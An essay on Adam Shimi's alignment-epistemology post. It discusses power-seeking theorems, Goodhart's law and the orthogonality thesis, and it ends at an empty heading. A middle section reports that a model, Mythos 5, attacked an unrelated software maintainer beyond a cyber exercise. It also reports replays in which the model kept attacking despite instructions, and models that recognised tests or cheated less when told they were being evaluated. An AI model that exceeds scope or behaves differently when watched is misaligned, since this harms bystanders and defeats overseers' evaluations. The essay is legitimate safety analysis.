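# Adam Shimi's "The Weird Epistemologies of Alignment": Reasoning About AI Systems That Do Not Yet Exist

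## What the post argues, and how its premise stands in 2026

Adam Shimi's *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (2021) is an essay on method in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Shimi opens with the example of someone who must cure a disease that will appear one day but hasn't yet. There are no patients or samples to study. A drug that would cure the disease might already exist, but giving it to healthy people wouldn't show whether it works. Shimi grants that a reader could be forgiven for giving up, and says alignment looks even more hopeless because nobody has yet seen the problem or built the technology in which it would arise.

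That technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. (Shimi writes "Human Level AI/Transformative AI/AGI", three overlapping names for roughly the same thing.) Shimi published the post on 11 October 2021 on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the EA Forum, connected discussion sites where alignment researchers publish much of their informal work. Shimi had written a PhD on the theory of distributed computing, which studies what a group of computers can and cannot work out together by exchanging messages. That training shows in the second half of the post, which explains three arguments about AI risk using theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can compute and what resources they need to do it.

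Shimi's central term is "epistemic strategy", meaning a way of producing knowledge. Running a drug trial and proving a theorem are both examples. Alignment researchers in 2021 were using several. Some did conceptual research, which relies on argument, definition and theory. Others did applied research, running experiments on existing AI models, either because they saw those models as the nearest available analogue of AGI or because they thought AGI might develop from them. These were usually large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Applied research looks like ordinary science, so most people would trust it more. Shimi asks how much of ordinary science's reliability it shares.

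### The science loop and the engineering loop

Science and engineering both depend on feedback loops, in which people use the result of one test or trial to correct the next attempt. Shimi describes the two loops separately, which is useful because they fail at different points.

Shimi borrows from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes science as taking theoretical ideas and finding ways to expose them to observation. Scientists build a model, derive a prediction, and test it. The test can be very indirect. Nobody sees a black hole, but astronomers can detect the light from matter falling into one. Historians of ancient Rome compare the surviving texts with what archaeologists dig up. These tests are possible because the object exists or once existed, and it leaves traces that can contradict the model. AGI leaves no such traces, so researchers can model it and make predictions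 about it, but they can't test those predictions.

Shimi argues that alignment researchers can connect their observations to AGI only by analogy or induction. Suppose a researcher predicts that a sufficiently capable AI system will hide its aims from its developers. No such system is available, so she tests the prediction on a smaller model. Her data describe only that model, so to apply them to AGI she must also argue that the two systems are alike in the respect that matters, and no experiment available to her can check that.

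Shimi describes engineering as a loop he calls tinkering, in which engineers try the best available solution, see how it fails, fix the fault or find another approach, and repeat. His examples are curing cancer and building the internet. One reader objected that modern engineers do the calculations for a bridge before they build it. In alignment, this loop breaks earlier than the scientific one, because engineers cannot try a first solution on the real system and learn from how it fails. Working on a toy version of the problem, or on a situation that seems analogous, may produce useful ideas, but a fix that works on the toy version has not been tested on the real system.

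Shimi then adds, in a single sentence, that AGI might be so dangerous that its builders get only one chance to implement a solution. This problem is separate from the absence of AGI, because it starts to matter once somebody builds it. If a failed attempt is bad enough, nobody will be in a position to correct it. In the disease example, this would be an epidemic so fast that the first batch of medicine has to work. Shimi (2022) does separate the two problems in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which lists direct access to the phenomenon and safe iteration as distinct items among six assumptions that alignment researchers should not make unexamined.

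### The three claims

From the two broken loops Shimi draws three claims:

1. Epistemic strategies from science and engineering do not dominate other strategies in alignment research.
2. Because knowledge in alignment is so hard to ground, researchers should use every epistemic strategy they can find "and get away with".
3. Researchers should make these strategies explicit and examine them. This covers the ones they take from science and engineering as well as the theoretical and philosophical ones common in conceptual research.

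Shimi's first claim is only that the standard methods need much more care in alignment. In other fields, he says, they are like tools so good that people can use them without thinking about how they work and still get mostly the result they wanted. An experiment on a language model is still some evidence in alignment, but it has to come with a reason for thinking that the result carries over.

The second claim is permissive and depends heavily on the phrase "get away with," but Shimi gives no general test for telling strange methods that work from those that do not. The only restraint comes from the third claim, because if a researcher states how an argument is supposed to produce knowledge, others can attack it at the right point.

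Shimi thinks the field's silence on this was causing problems in 2021. Machine learning researchers assumed that work which looked like science must be useful for alignment, but he says some of it did not help with the problem and may have made AI more capable instead. Critics dismissed conceptual work as not concrete enough without asking what it was meant to show. Others rejected applied work solely because it used current models. Newcomers who had learned a handful of methods picked up the vocabulary but then had trouble contributing.

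Shimi thinks science and engineering can still contribute to alignment. An earlier draft concluded that they "can't do anything for us", but he quotes that line in the published post and rejects it. He also denies that alignment is unique, since many fields, including natural sciences, use stranger methods than the textbook loop, as do most attempts to predict the future. He thinks alignment deserves special care because researchers cannot experiment on the real problem and because so much may depend on the answer.

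### Does the technology still not exist?

The whole argument depends on the premise that the AI systems it concerns do not exist yet. In the discussion under the post, Shimi wrote that he wanted to align the kind of system people were likely to get in 15 to 30 years, which from 2021 means between 2036 and 2051. By 2026, the premise already holds less well.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's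 coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who took the same tests.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had finished. It found that the doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

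The tasks are also largely software tasks, while AGI by definition covers most of what people do, so a strict reader can still say that AGI does not exist. But researchers now have more than distant analogues to study. The second argument in Shimi's account, that a result from the available system also applies to the feared one, therefore has a much smaller gap to bridge than it did in 2021.

### A real failure, replayed

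The other half of the premise was that the problem had not yet appeared. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The exercise used a simulated network, but the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records no real-world harm.

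AISI's researchers then replayed the failure under changed conditions. When a model on a long task runs out of room for its history, the surrounding software condenses the earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack, edited it, and let the model continue. A separate program with no internet access simulated the outside world's replies, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

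In its written reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. The edits tested whether that mistake explained the attack. If it did, correct information should have stopped the attack, so the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Separately from the task, they also asked the model directly who the maintainer was and what the exercise allowed.

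The prediction failed. After about four edits, the model usually identified the attack as harmful and out of scope when asked directly, but its conduct on the task did not change. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

So lack of information was not a good explanation, and Järviniemi and colleagues proposed motivated reasoning instead, meaning that the model's reasoning drifts towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the assigned task acceptably. They drew up 15 types of plainly invalid justification and counted them in the answers of several models. Mythos 5 produced the most. Every invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They suspect that training which rewards task completion causes this,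 but they call their evidence for that indirect because they could not see the training process.

Whether or not the second hypothesis is right, the researchers completed the loop that Shimi said was missing. They derived a prediction from a model of a failure, tested it on a system that had actually misbehaved, and found that the prediction was wrong. Nobody could have run this experiment in 2021, because there was no failure of this kind to study.

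The results also show something like an engineering loop. The same team built 100 simulated hacking exercises, ran eight models through them, and counted how often each model tried to attack an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
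| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

A fault showed up in Mythos 5, and later Anthropic models had less of it, which on its face looks like tinkering at its best.

### What the replays leave untested

The OpenAI rows show the risk of reading too much into a good score. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but when Järviniemi and colleagues examined its reasoning, the main stated reason for stopping was that the attack faced practical obstacles. Harm and scope came up less often. The rate rose to 7% and then 32% in its more capable successors. A developer who concluded from GPT-5.5's zero that the next model would be safe would have made exactly the mistake Shimi described, which is to generalize from a sound experiment on one system to the next system.

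The Anthropic rows have a different weakness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of the simulated exercises, while the later Anthropic models, which behaved better, raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models may simply have recognised what the exercise was for. Such suspicion has since become common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

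At least one experiment gives direct evidence that telling a recent model about a test can change what it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line at the start of the instructions, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

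The bias can also run the other way. In 89% of the simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described its tools' results as fabricated. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it would in the real world, so Astra's 32% could be too high. AISI advises other evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model seems to know it is in a simulation.

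This is a new kind of gap for Shimi's argument. In 2021, researchers couldn't test the systems he was writing about because those systems didn't exist yet. By 2026 they can, but part of what they measure is how the systems respond to being tested. People who study human subjects have long dealt with this problem, but in AISI's table the models with the best scores are largely the ones whose scores are hardest to interpret.

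### One try or many

All of this evidence comes from failures that people survived and could examine afterwards. Writers still disagree about whether the decisive failure will be like that.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the optimistic side in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to enter consequential work slowly, and argue that a system would have to be shown to be reliable in less critical settings long before anyone gave it real power. A system that badly misinterprets what people want would fail in those earlier settings. On this view, correcting problems step by step is enough because the less dangerous uses come first.

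Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny that the order helps. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also from 2025, they divide the future into the time before AI can overpower humanity and the time after. They argue that engineers can learn from mistakes in the first period, but that the resulting methods must then work in the second, under conditions nobody has tested and with no chance to correct a serious mistake.

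The 2026 evidence partly supports each side. The rise across the three OpenAI models was steep, but it appeared in a simulation, where it hurt nobody, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their argument also depends on early trials being informative, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a trial would pass without showing how it behaves elsewhere. This is probably the most serious current problem for the step-by-step view, and it does not depend on a sudden jump in ability.

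In practice, developers are relying on the steps. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judges severe hidden misalignment in its current models very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models. It notes, among other limitations of this argument, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

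*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, treats the number of tries as dependent on how the work goes. Overseers increasingly need AI help to supervise AI, and they can trust that help only while they can still catch and fix uncooperative tendencies in it. As long as they keep pace, each failure they find improves the tools for finding the next one. If they fall behind, they lose those tools, and the loss of control is stable.

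## Three arguments about AI risk explained through theoretical computer science

None of the three arguments about AI risk in *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* came from experiments on the kinds of AI systems they describe, which Shimi thinks is partly why people find them strange. He uses comparisons with theoretical computer science to work out what kind of knowledge each argument gives and where a critic should attack it, though the comparison with the most mathematics behind it is the loosest.

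### Convergent subgoals and smoothed analysis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples of these convergent subgoals are staying switched on and gaining resources. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips will make more of them if nobody turns it off. Shimi stresses that the thesis is about most goals, not all, and does not describe how people actually choose goals for AI systems. He compares it with an old puzzle about an algorithm.

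The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, solves linear programs, such as working out how much of each product a factory should make given limits on labour and materials. The limits define a many-sided shape containing all the possible plans, and the best plan lies at one of its corners. The method moves from corner to corner, improving the plan at each step, until no neighbouring corner is better. This is fast in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems shaped like a slightly squashed cube, on which the method can visit every corner. Each extra variable doubles the number of corners, so a problem with 50 variables has about a million billion of them. Complexity theorists usually judge an algorithm by its slowest input, and by that standard simplex is too slow to use.

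Averaging over random inputs gives a much better figure, but a random linear program looks little like one from a factory. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a measure in between. If T(x) is the running time on input x, the three measures are:

- Worst case: the maximum of T(x) over all inputs x.
- Average case: the average of T(r) over random inputs r.
- Smoothed case: the maximum, over all inputs x, of the average of T(x + noise), where the noise is random and small compared with x.

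Suppose that one input in a million takes 1,000,000 steps and the rest take 10. The worst case is 1,000,000 and the average is about 11. If the slow inputs are scattered, a little noise almost always turns a slow input into a fast one, so the smoothed figure is also about 11. If they are all in one clump, the average is still about 11, but noise around the middle of the clump only leads to other slow inputs, so the smoothed figure is close to 1,000,000. Unlike a low average, a low smoothed figure therefore rules out such clumps.

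In a short survey, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng explain the name with a graph of running time against input. The smoothed complexity is the height of the tallest peak left after the graph is blurred slightly. They proved that for simplex this height grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The original bound grew with the 86th power of the number of constraints. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) gives a bound that depends on that number only through its logarithm.

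### Turner's reshuffled goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turn a version of Bostrom's thesis into theorems. They study an optimal agent, which moves among a finite set of states, each with a reward, and collects as much reward as possible. Because nobody knows what rewards a future system will have, they take any reward function, list every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states (the full list is called an orbit), and count how many of the reshuffled versions favour each action.

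Suppose a household robot can either switch itself off or stay on, and if it stays on, it can settle in the kitchen or the garden. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes.

| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |

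Staying on wins in four of the six cases because two of the three outcomes lie behind it. With 99 rooms, it would win in 99 of 100 cases.

The general proof starts with any reward function that makes switching off best and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for the kitchen, which makes staying on best. Every goal that favours switching off therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so goals that favour switching off can never be the majority of an orbit. Turner and colleagues prove such results for environments with the right symmetry, roughly those in which one option contains a relabelled copy of another. They conclude that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

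Shimi pictures both results as a flat landscape with a few steep peaks, which are the slow inputs for simplex and the goals without convergent subgoals for Turner. Random error helps a programmer, who wants to avoid the peaks, but hurts an alignment researcher, who wants to land on one. Shimi warns that this reversal can easily cause confusion, but he says both results still give the same kind of knowledge, which is about the shape of the landscape.

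### Small noise is not a reshuffle

The analogy has a more serious problem than the inversion. Spielman and Teng add a little noise to each input, whereas Turner and colleagues count every possible reshuffle, including those that turn the best outcome into the worst.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 3 for being off, 2 for the kitchen and 1 for the garden. An error of less than half a point in each reward can't change their order, so the robot still switches off. Its goal is in the minority of the orbit, but the goals close to it also accept shutdown. Spielman and Teng proved that no neighbourhood of inputs is slow on average. The matching claim about goals would be that no neighbourhood consists mostly of goals that accept shutdown, and this three-outcome example disproves it.

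A better match is an older model that Spielman and Teng describe as a precursor to their own. In 1983, Mordecai Haimovich and Ilan Adler independently studied linear programs whose numbers were fixed but whose inequalities had randomly chosen directions. They averaged the running time over the random choices, then took the maximum over all sets of numbers. This model also combines a worst case with an average, but Spielman and Teng say the random choice "cannot be viewed as a perturbation", because different choices give radically different programs. Swapping the rewards for helping and harming someone is a change of this kind.

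Shimi saw that the noise was a weak point. He suggests a critic could argue that people choose goals for AI in a way that aims at the peaks, or that they choose from a smaller set of goals in which the peaks are broader. For Turner's version, he proposes counting only small permutations. If the robot's rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can only stay as they are or have one swap between rewards next to each other in rank, switching off stays best in two cases out of three, compared with two out of six for the full orbit. So the answer depends on which mistakes designers are likely to make, and we can't learn that by counting permutations.

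The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines choosing between helping an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would put helping at −100 and robbing at 1, but different parents and a different upbringing would not easily have given him those values. If he could also blackmail or murder her, the share of permutations that favour a crime would rise from a half to three quarters, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

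He also changes the environment by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. (In the robot example, splitting "off" into three sleep modes is enough, since the top reward then falls on one of them in three fifths of the reshuffles.) Thorstad argues that this weakens the argument from power-seeking whether or not a real AI system would go to Dreamland. If it would, its designers have an easy fix. If it would instead see that all those states amount to being off, then the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. This objection is hard to answer because the mathematics does not settle how finely a modeller should divide up the world.

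Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others, that designers try to specify good rewards, and that real systems are rarely optimal. They also say that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They still worry that designers may find it hard to specify a goal without bad incentives. That may well be true, but the claim needs evidence about how designers go wrong.

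Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any decision procedure that can be redirected from one set of outcomes to another by changing a parameter, which includes many imperfect ones. The proof still works by counting parameter settings, and it doesn't establish which settings training will produce.

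Turner later came to doubt what the theorems show about trained systems. The original theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, which he came to see as a misconception about how training works. A reward mostly determines how strongly each example changes the system, and the system need not end up with reward as its goal. He thinks the 2022 version of the theorems makes this mistake less badly. By 2024 he had withdrawn his endorsement of an essay he wrote that used the theorems to explain why alignment is hard. He still considered the essay's technical explanations correct, but he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent proving such theorems.

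*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about smoothed analysis, pointing out that in most real linear programs fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, while Spielman and Teng's noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise leaves the zeros unchanged, one standard version of simplex can still take exponentially long on the squashed cube. The theory also gives better guarantees when the data are noisier, whereas software makers advise users to supply the most precise data they can. Bach and colleagues chose their assumptions only after studying textbooks, source code and manuals and interviewing developers. From those assumptions, they proved that simplex runs in polynomial time.

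The equivalent for convergent subgoals would be a theorem that starts from how companies train AI systems and which errors they make. Turner's permutations, like Spielman and Teng's noise, are easier to analyze mathematically than to find in practice.

### Goodhart's law and reductions

Goodhart's law concerns the difficulty of specifying an agent's goal, which the power-seeking theorems take as given. It holds that a measure that tracks what we want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises it strongly. In Shimi's example, you put on your running shoes only when you go for a run, so putting them on is a good sign of running. If you set out to maximise how often you put them on, you will spend your days putting them on and taking them off. AI systems do this too. Thorstad cites an agent whose designers rewarded it for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head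 and stopped watering.

Alignment researchers use the law to argue that a small error in specifying a goal can lead to a very bad result. Shimi considers an objection to this argument. The law seems to require a true objective that the measure drifts away from, but people's values change. Shimi says he wants different things than he did ten years earlier. If there is no fixed target, it isn't obvious that the law applies.

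His answer relies on reductions, which computer scientists use to compare how hard two problems are. Problem A reduces to problem B if any method for solving B would also give a method for solving A. For example, anyone who can run a marathon can run 5 km, so if you can't run 5 km, you can't run a marathon. If A is hard, then B must be hard too, but B can be hard even when A is easy. It is therefore most useful to prove impossibility for the easiest version of a problem, because the result then applies to the harder versions as well.

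A famous result from distributed computing, the field of Shimi's PhD, shows how useful this is. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement among a group of computers if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. The case of two crashes needs no separate proof, because a procedure that could handle up to two could also handle one.

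Shimi suggests treating values in the same way. A fixed target is a moving target that moves by zero, so a method that could hit every moving target could also hit every fixed one. If no method can hit every fixed target, then no method can hit every moving target either, and the critic's point about changing values does not remove the difficulty. Shimi calls the question of whether the moving target really is harder "debatable and debated". He wants people to argue about which problem is harder instead of whether true values exist.

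The step is logically sound, but it concerns moving targets in general. People's values are one particular moving target, and they may be easier to hit than a fixed one. For example, a music service's listener might gradually come to like whatever it plays. If her taste starts 8 units away from the service's choices and moves half the remaining distance each month, the gap shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If her taste were fixed, the gap would stay at 8. When her taste moves, the service hits its target without ever learning what she liked. Many people would call that a failure, but they must then believe that her earlier taste counts or that some ways of changing a person's taste are illegitimate. Either way, their objective is more definite than "whatever she wants at the time".

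The same gap between a general problem and a particular case made the simplex algorithm puzzling. It can perform terribly on some linear programs, but it mostly does fine on the ones people actually have.

The other difficulty is that a reduction transfers an impossibility that has already been proved, whereas Goodhart's law is a generalisation from cases and has exceptions. For example, suppose a score is always within one point of every option's true value. However hard anyone optimises that score, the highest-scoring option can be at most two points worse than the best one, because its score is at most one point too high and the best option's score is at most one point too low.

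The running shoes fail as a measure because the link between shoes and running only held while nobody was trying to exploit it. So the hard part is finding a measure that stays accurate even on options nobody has tried yet. For powerful AI that may be impossible in practice, but Goodhart's law doesn't prove it, and a reduction can't either.

### The orthogonality thesis and the barriers to P versus NP

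Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that competence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable AI system can have almost any goal. The thesis is a reply to people who doubt that careful specification matters much. They argue that alignment would come by default, because a sufficiently competent system would work out what we meant and correct itself. But a system built to make paperclips might understand that nobody wants the world turned into paperclips and carry on anyway, because it can understand what people want without caring about it.

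Shimi compares the thesis with a set of results about P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Checking a completed sudoku is quick, but filling one in seems to take much longer. The question is whether the two classes are the same. When Shimi wrote in 2021, complexity theorists had worked on it for fifty years without an answer, but they had proved that three kinds of argument could not settle it alone.

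The oldest of these barriers, relativisation, concerns proofs that would still work if every computer in them could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. A proof that works with every oracle would have to give the same answer with both oracles, so it cannot settle whether P equals NP.

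In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed the limits of what they called natural proofs, which try to show that P and NP differ by finding an easily recognised property that most functions have and all quickly computable functions lack. If certain strong forms of cryptography exist, no such proof can work, because anyone could use the property to break the cryptography. The third barrier is algebrisation. Researchers had got round the first barrier, the oracle problem, on other questions by translating logic into polynomials, but Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that those techniques are not enough to settle P versus NP.

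Complexity theorists can use these results to check a proposed proof by asking how it gets past each barrier, though none of the results shows whether P equals NP. Shimi thinks the orthogonality thesis can be used the same way in alignment. An argument for alignment by default is flawed if it relies only on the system's competence. Bostrom himself accepts that the thesis is not literally true everywhere, since some goals may require a minimum of competence. A very simple program cannot aim to cure cancer, for instance. But this exception doesn't weaken the thesis as a check on such arguments, because it gives no reason to think competence will produce good goals.

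The comparison with relativisation is closer than Shimi makes it. Baker, Gill and Solovay ruled out a whole class of proofs by constructing two cases that have different answers, even though every proof in the class applies equally to both. For the orthogonality thesis, we imagine two equally competent systems, one with good goals and one without. An argument from competence alone applies equally to both, so it can't show that a competent system must have good goals.

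Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed their two oracles and proved what each one does, whereas Bostrom's badly directed superintelligence is a thought experiment. The barriers are theorems (with a cryptographic assumption in the case of natural proofs), while the thesis is a philosophical claim that most people find plausible on reflection. Mathematicians can also often check whether a proof relativises, but it is less clear when an argument relies on competence alone.

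Thorstad replies to the argument from power-seeking that language models have a good grasp of morality, so they are unlikely to follow a badly stated goal to a monstrous conclusion. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. If this only showed that the model understands morality, the orthogonality thesis would block the inference that it would act morally. But Thorstad also appeals to the broad range of data and environments that shape such models, and an argument about how training forms goals can get past that barrier. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the evidence, and one model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do.

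The UK AI Security Institute's replays of Mythos 5 are better evidence, because the model could label the attack harmful when asked and still continue it. In 2021 the thesis had only imagined systems to support it, but Mythos 5 is a real system in which a correct moral judgement did not control behaviour. The replays do not show that it has an alien final goal.

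## Readers' comparisons with neuroscience, cosmology and engineering

Shimi compared alignment with the field he knew best, and readers responded with comparisons to the fields they knew best. *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* received 110 points and ten comments on LessWrong, and 28 points and no comments on the EA Forum. Three of the four readers who commented named another field with similar problems. Koen Holtman thought Shimi had got engineering wrong, and their argument takes up most of the thread.

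### Neuroscience and pure mathematics

Adam Shai, in *All of Adam Shai's Comments + Replies*, asked how much these strategies differ from everyday research. Experimental neuroscientists have brains to study, but Shai said they don't have a good idea of what to look for or which experiment to run next. They take inspiration from philosophy, very simple models, thought experiments and even results that just seem beautiful. Then they need a story, often not fully formal, that connects a task they can run in the lab with the more complicated world outside. Neuroscientists disagree about whether any of this work reveals how the brain works.

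Shimi agreed with most of this. He thought it would be worth studying how people in almost any discipline get their knowledge, and he wanted to borrow methods from many disciplines. But he suggested that alignment is more like trying to cure a disease of the human brain with access only to the brains of very old species in our evolutionary lineage. A researcher could still learn a lot about neurons from those brains, but she would never see the disease if it attacked a region that those ancestors lacked. By contrast, a neuroscientist who doubts a lab task can at least try a more natural task with the same kind of brain.

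Shai also suggested that pure mathematics might be a better model for alignment than theoretical computer science. Shimi disagreed. He said pure mathematicians study abstractions for their own sake and don't check them against the world. Computer scientists work almost as abstractly, but they drop an abstraction if it gives them no insight into computation.

His example is the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Complexity theorists wanted a definition of "solvable in practice" that matched the fast algorithms people have and was also mathematically convenient. If they had drawn the line at n³ steps for an input of size n, a program that ran an n³ procedure n times would take n⁴ steps and fall outside the definition, even though it simply combines acceptable pieces. Polynomials avoid this problem because multiplying two polynomials gives another polynomial.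 But P also includes some absurd cases. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, an input of size 1,000 takes one second at n³ and about 30 trillion years at n¹⁰.

Shimi defends the complexity class P by saying that every problem known to be in it has an algorithm that needs at most about n³ steps. This mostly works as a rule of thumb, but it is too strong. When Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved in 2002 that testing whether a number is prime is in P, their bound on the number of steps was roughly the 12th power of the number of digits.

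I doubt the example helps alignment as much as Shimi hoped.

Theorists trust the complexity class P as a definition of efficient computation because programmers have run polynomial algorithms for decades and found most of them fast. Alignment researchers in 2021 had no such record when they chose formal definitions for words like "goal" and "agent".

### Cosmology and psychology

Another reader had done doctoral work on the universe's first 380,000 years or so, before it became transparent to light. Cosmologists can't experiment on that period or see it directly, so they extrapolate what they know far beyond where it is trustworthy. The reader had no lessons to offer from this. As far as the reader could see, everyone relied on personal intuition. They disagreed spectacularly about how to apply probability to possible histories of the universe and made very little attempt to find out why,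 though others may have tried elsewhere, the reader allowed.

Some theories of the early universe produce infinitely many regions, and cosmologists would like to know what fraction of them resemble ours. A dispute about this can easily get stuck because, with infinitely many regions, the fraction depends on the order of counting. If you count the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are even. If you list two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), you still reach every number eventually, but only a third of your list is even. David Thorstad's Dreamland objection to counting an AI system's possible goals has much the same form, because the answer there also depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities.

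Shimi didn't reply to this comment, but his own examples of black holes and ancient Rome suggest an answer. The early universe existed and left traces. Light from the moment it became transparent reaches our telescopes in a pattern of slightly warmer and cooler patches, and any theory of earlier times has to match that pattern. The proposal that galaxies formed mainly around cosmic strings, for instance, didn't match it.

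The remaining reader compared alignment with psychology, where some critics say "physics envy" led psychologists who wanted their field to look respectable to promote experiments at the expense of observation and philosophy. Shimi had a similar worry about machine learning researchers who assume that anything resembling science must help with alignment. But these concerns would be a poor reason to run fewer experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's replays of Mythos 5 ruled out a reasonable explanation of the attack, which philosophy probably could not have done.

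### Bridges and proofs

Holtman complained that Shimi had left out the main way engineers work. Engineers designing a modern bridge use mathematics and materials science to check the design beforehand, rather than building it to see whether it falls down. They can also choose a design that is easy to analyse, whereas a biologist has to study organisms as they evolved. Holtman thought people on the forum talked about AGI too much as if it had evolved. He said this might help to prove that the alignment problem exists but wouldn't help much to solve it.

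Shimi answered that engineers can only calculate once they have the relevant science. For thousands of years, people built bridges by tinkering, without that science. If alignment lacks the science it needs, calculation is even less feasible there than tinkering.

Holtman's preferred tool was formal methods, in which a programmer states mathematically what a program must do and proves that it does so. He and Shimi both knew the field well, but their experience had left them with opposite opinions of it. Holtman had worked on it at Eindhoven University in the 1990s. Shimi had studied engineering in Toulouse, a French centre for the field, and then done his PhD in a formal methods lab.

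Holtman follows the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's slogan of "designing proof and program hand in hand", rather than proposing to check finished code. Suppose several programs transfer money between bank accounts, and each must lock both accounts before it moves anything. If one program locks account 1 and needs account 2, while another has locked account 2 and needs account 1, both wait forever. To prove that this never happens, a programmer has to rule out any ring of programs in which each waits for an account that the next one holds. While working out the proof, she notices that no such ring can exist if every program waits only for accounts with higher numbers than those it already holds, since the numbers can't keep rising all the way round. So she writes the code to lock the lower-numbered account first.

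### Speed and incentives

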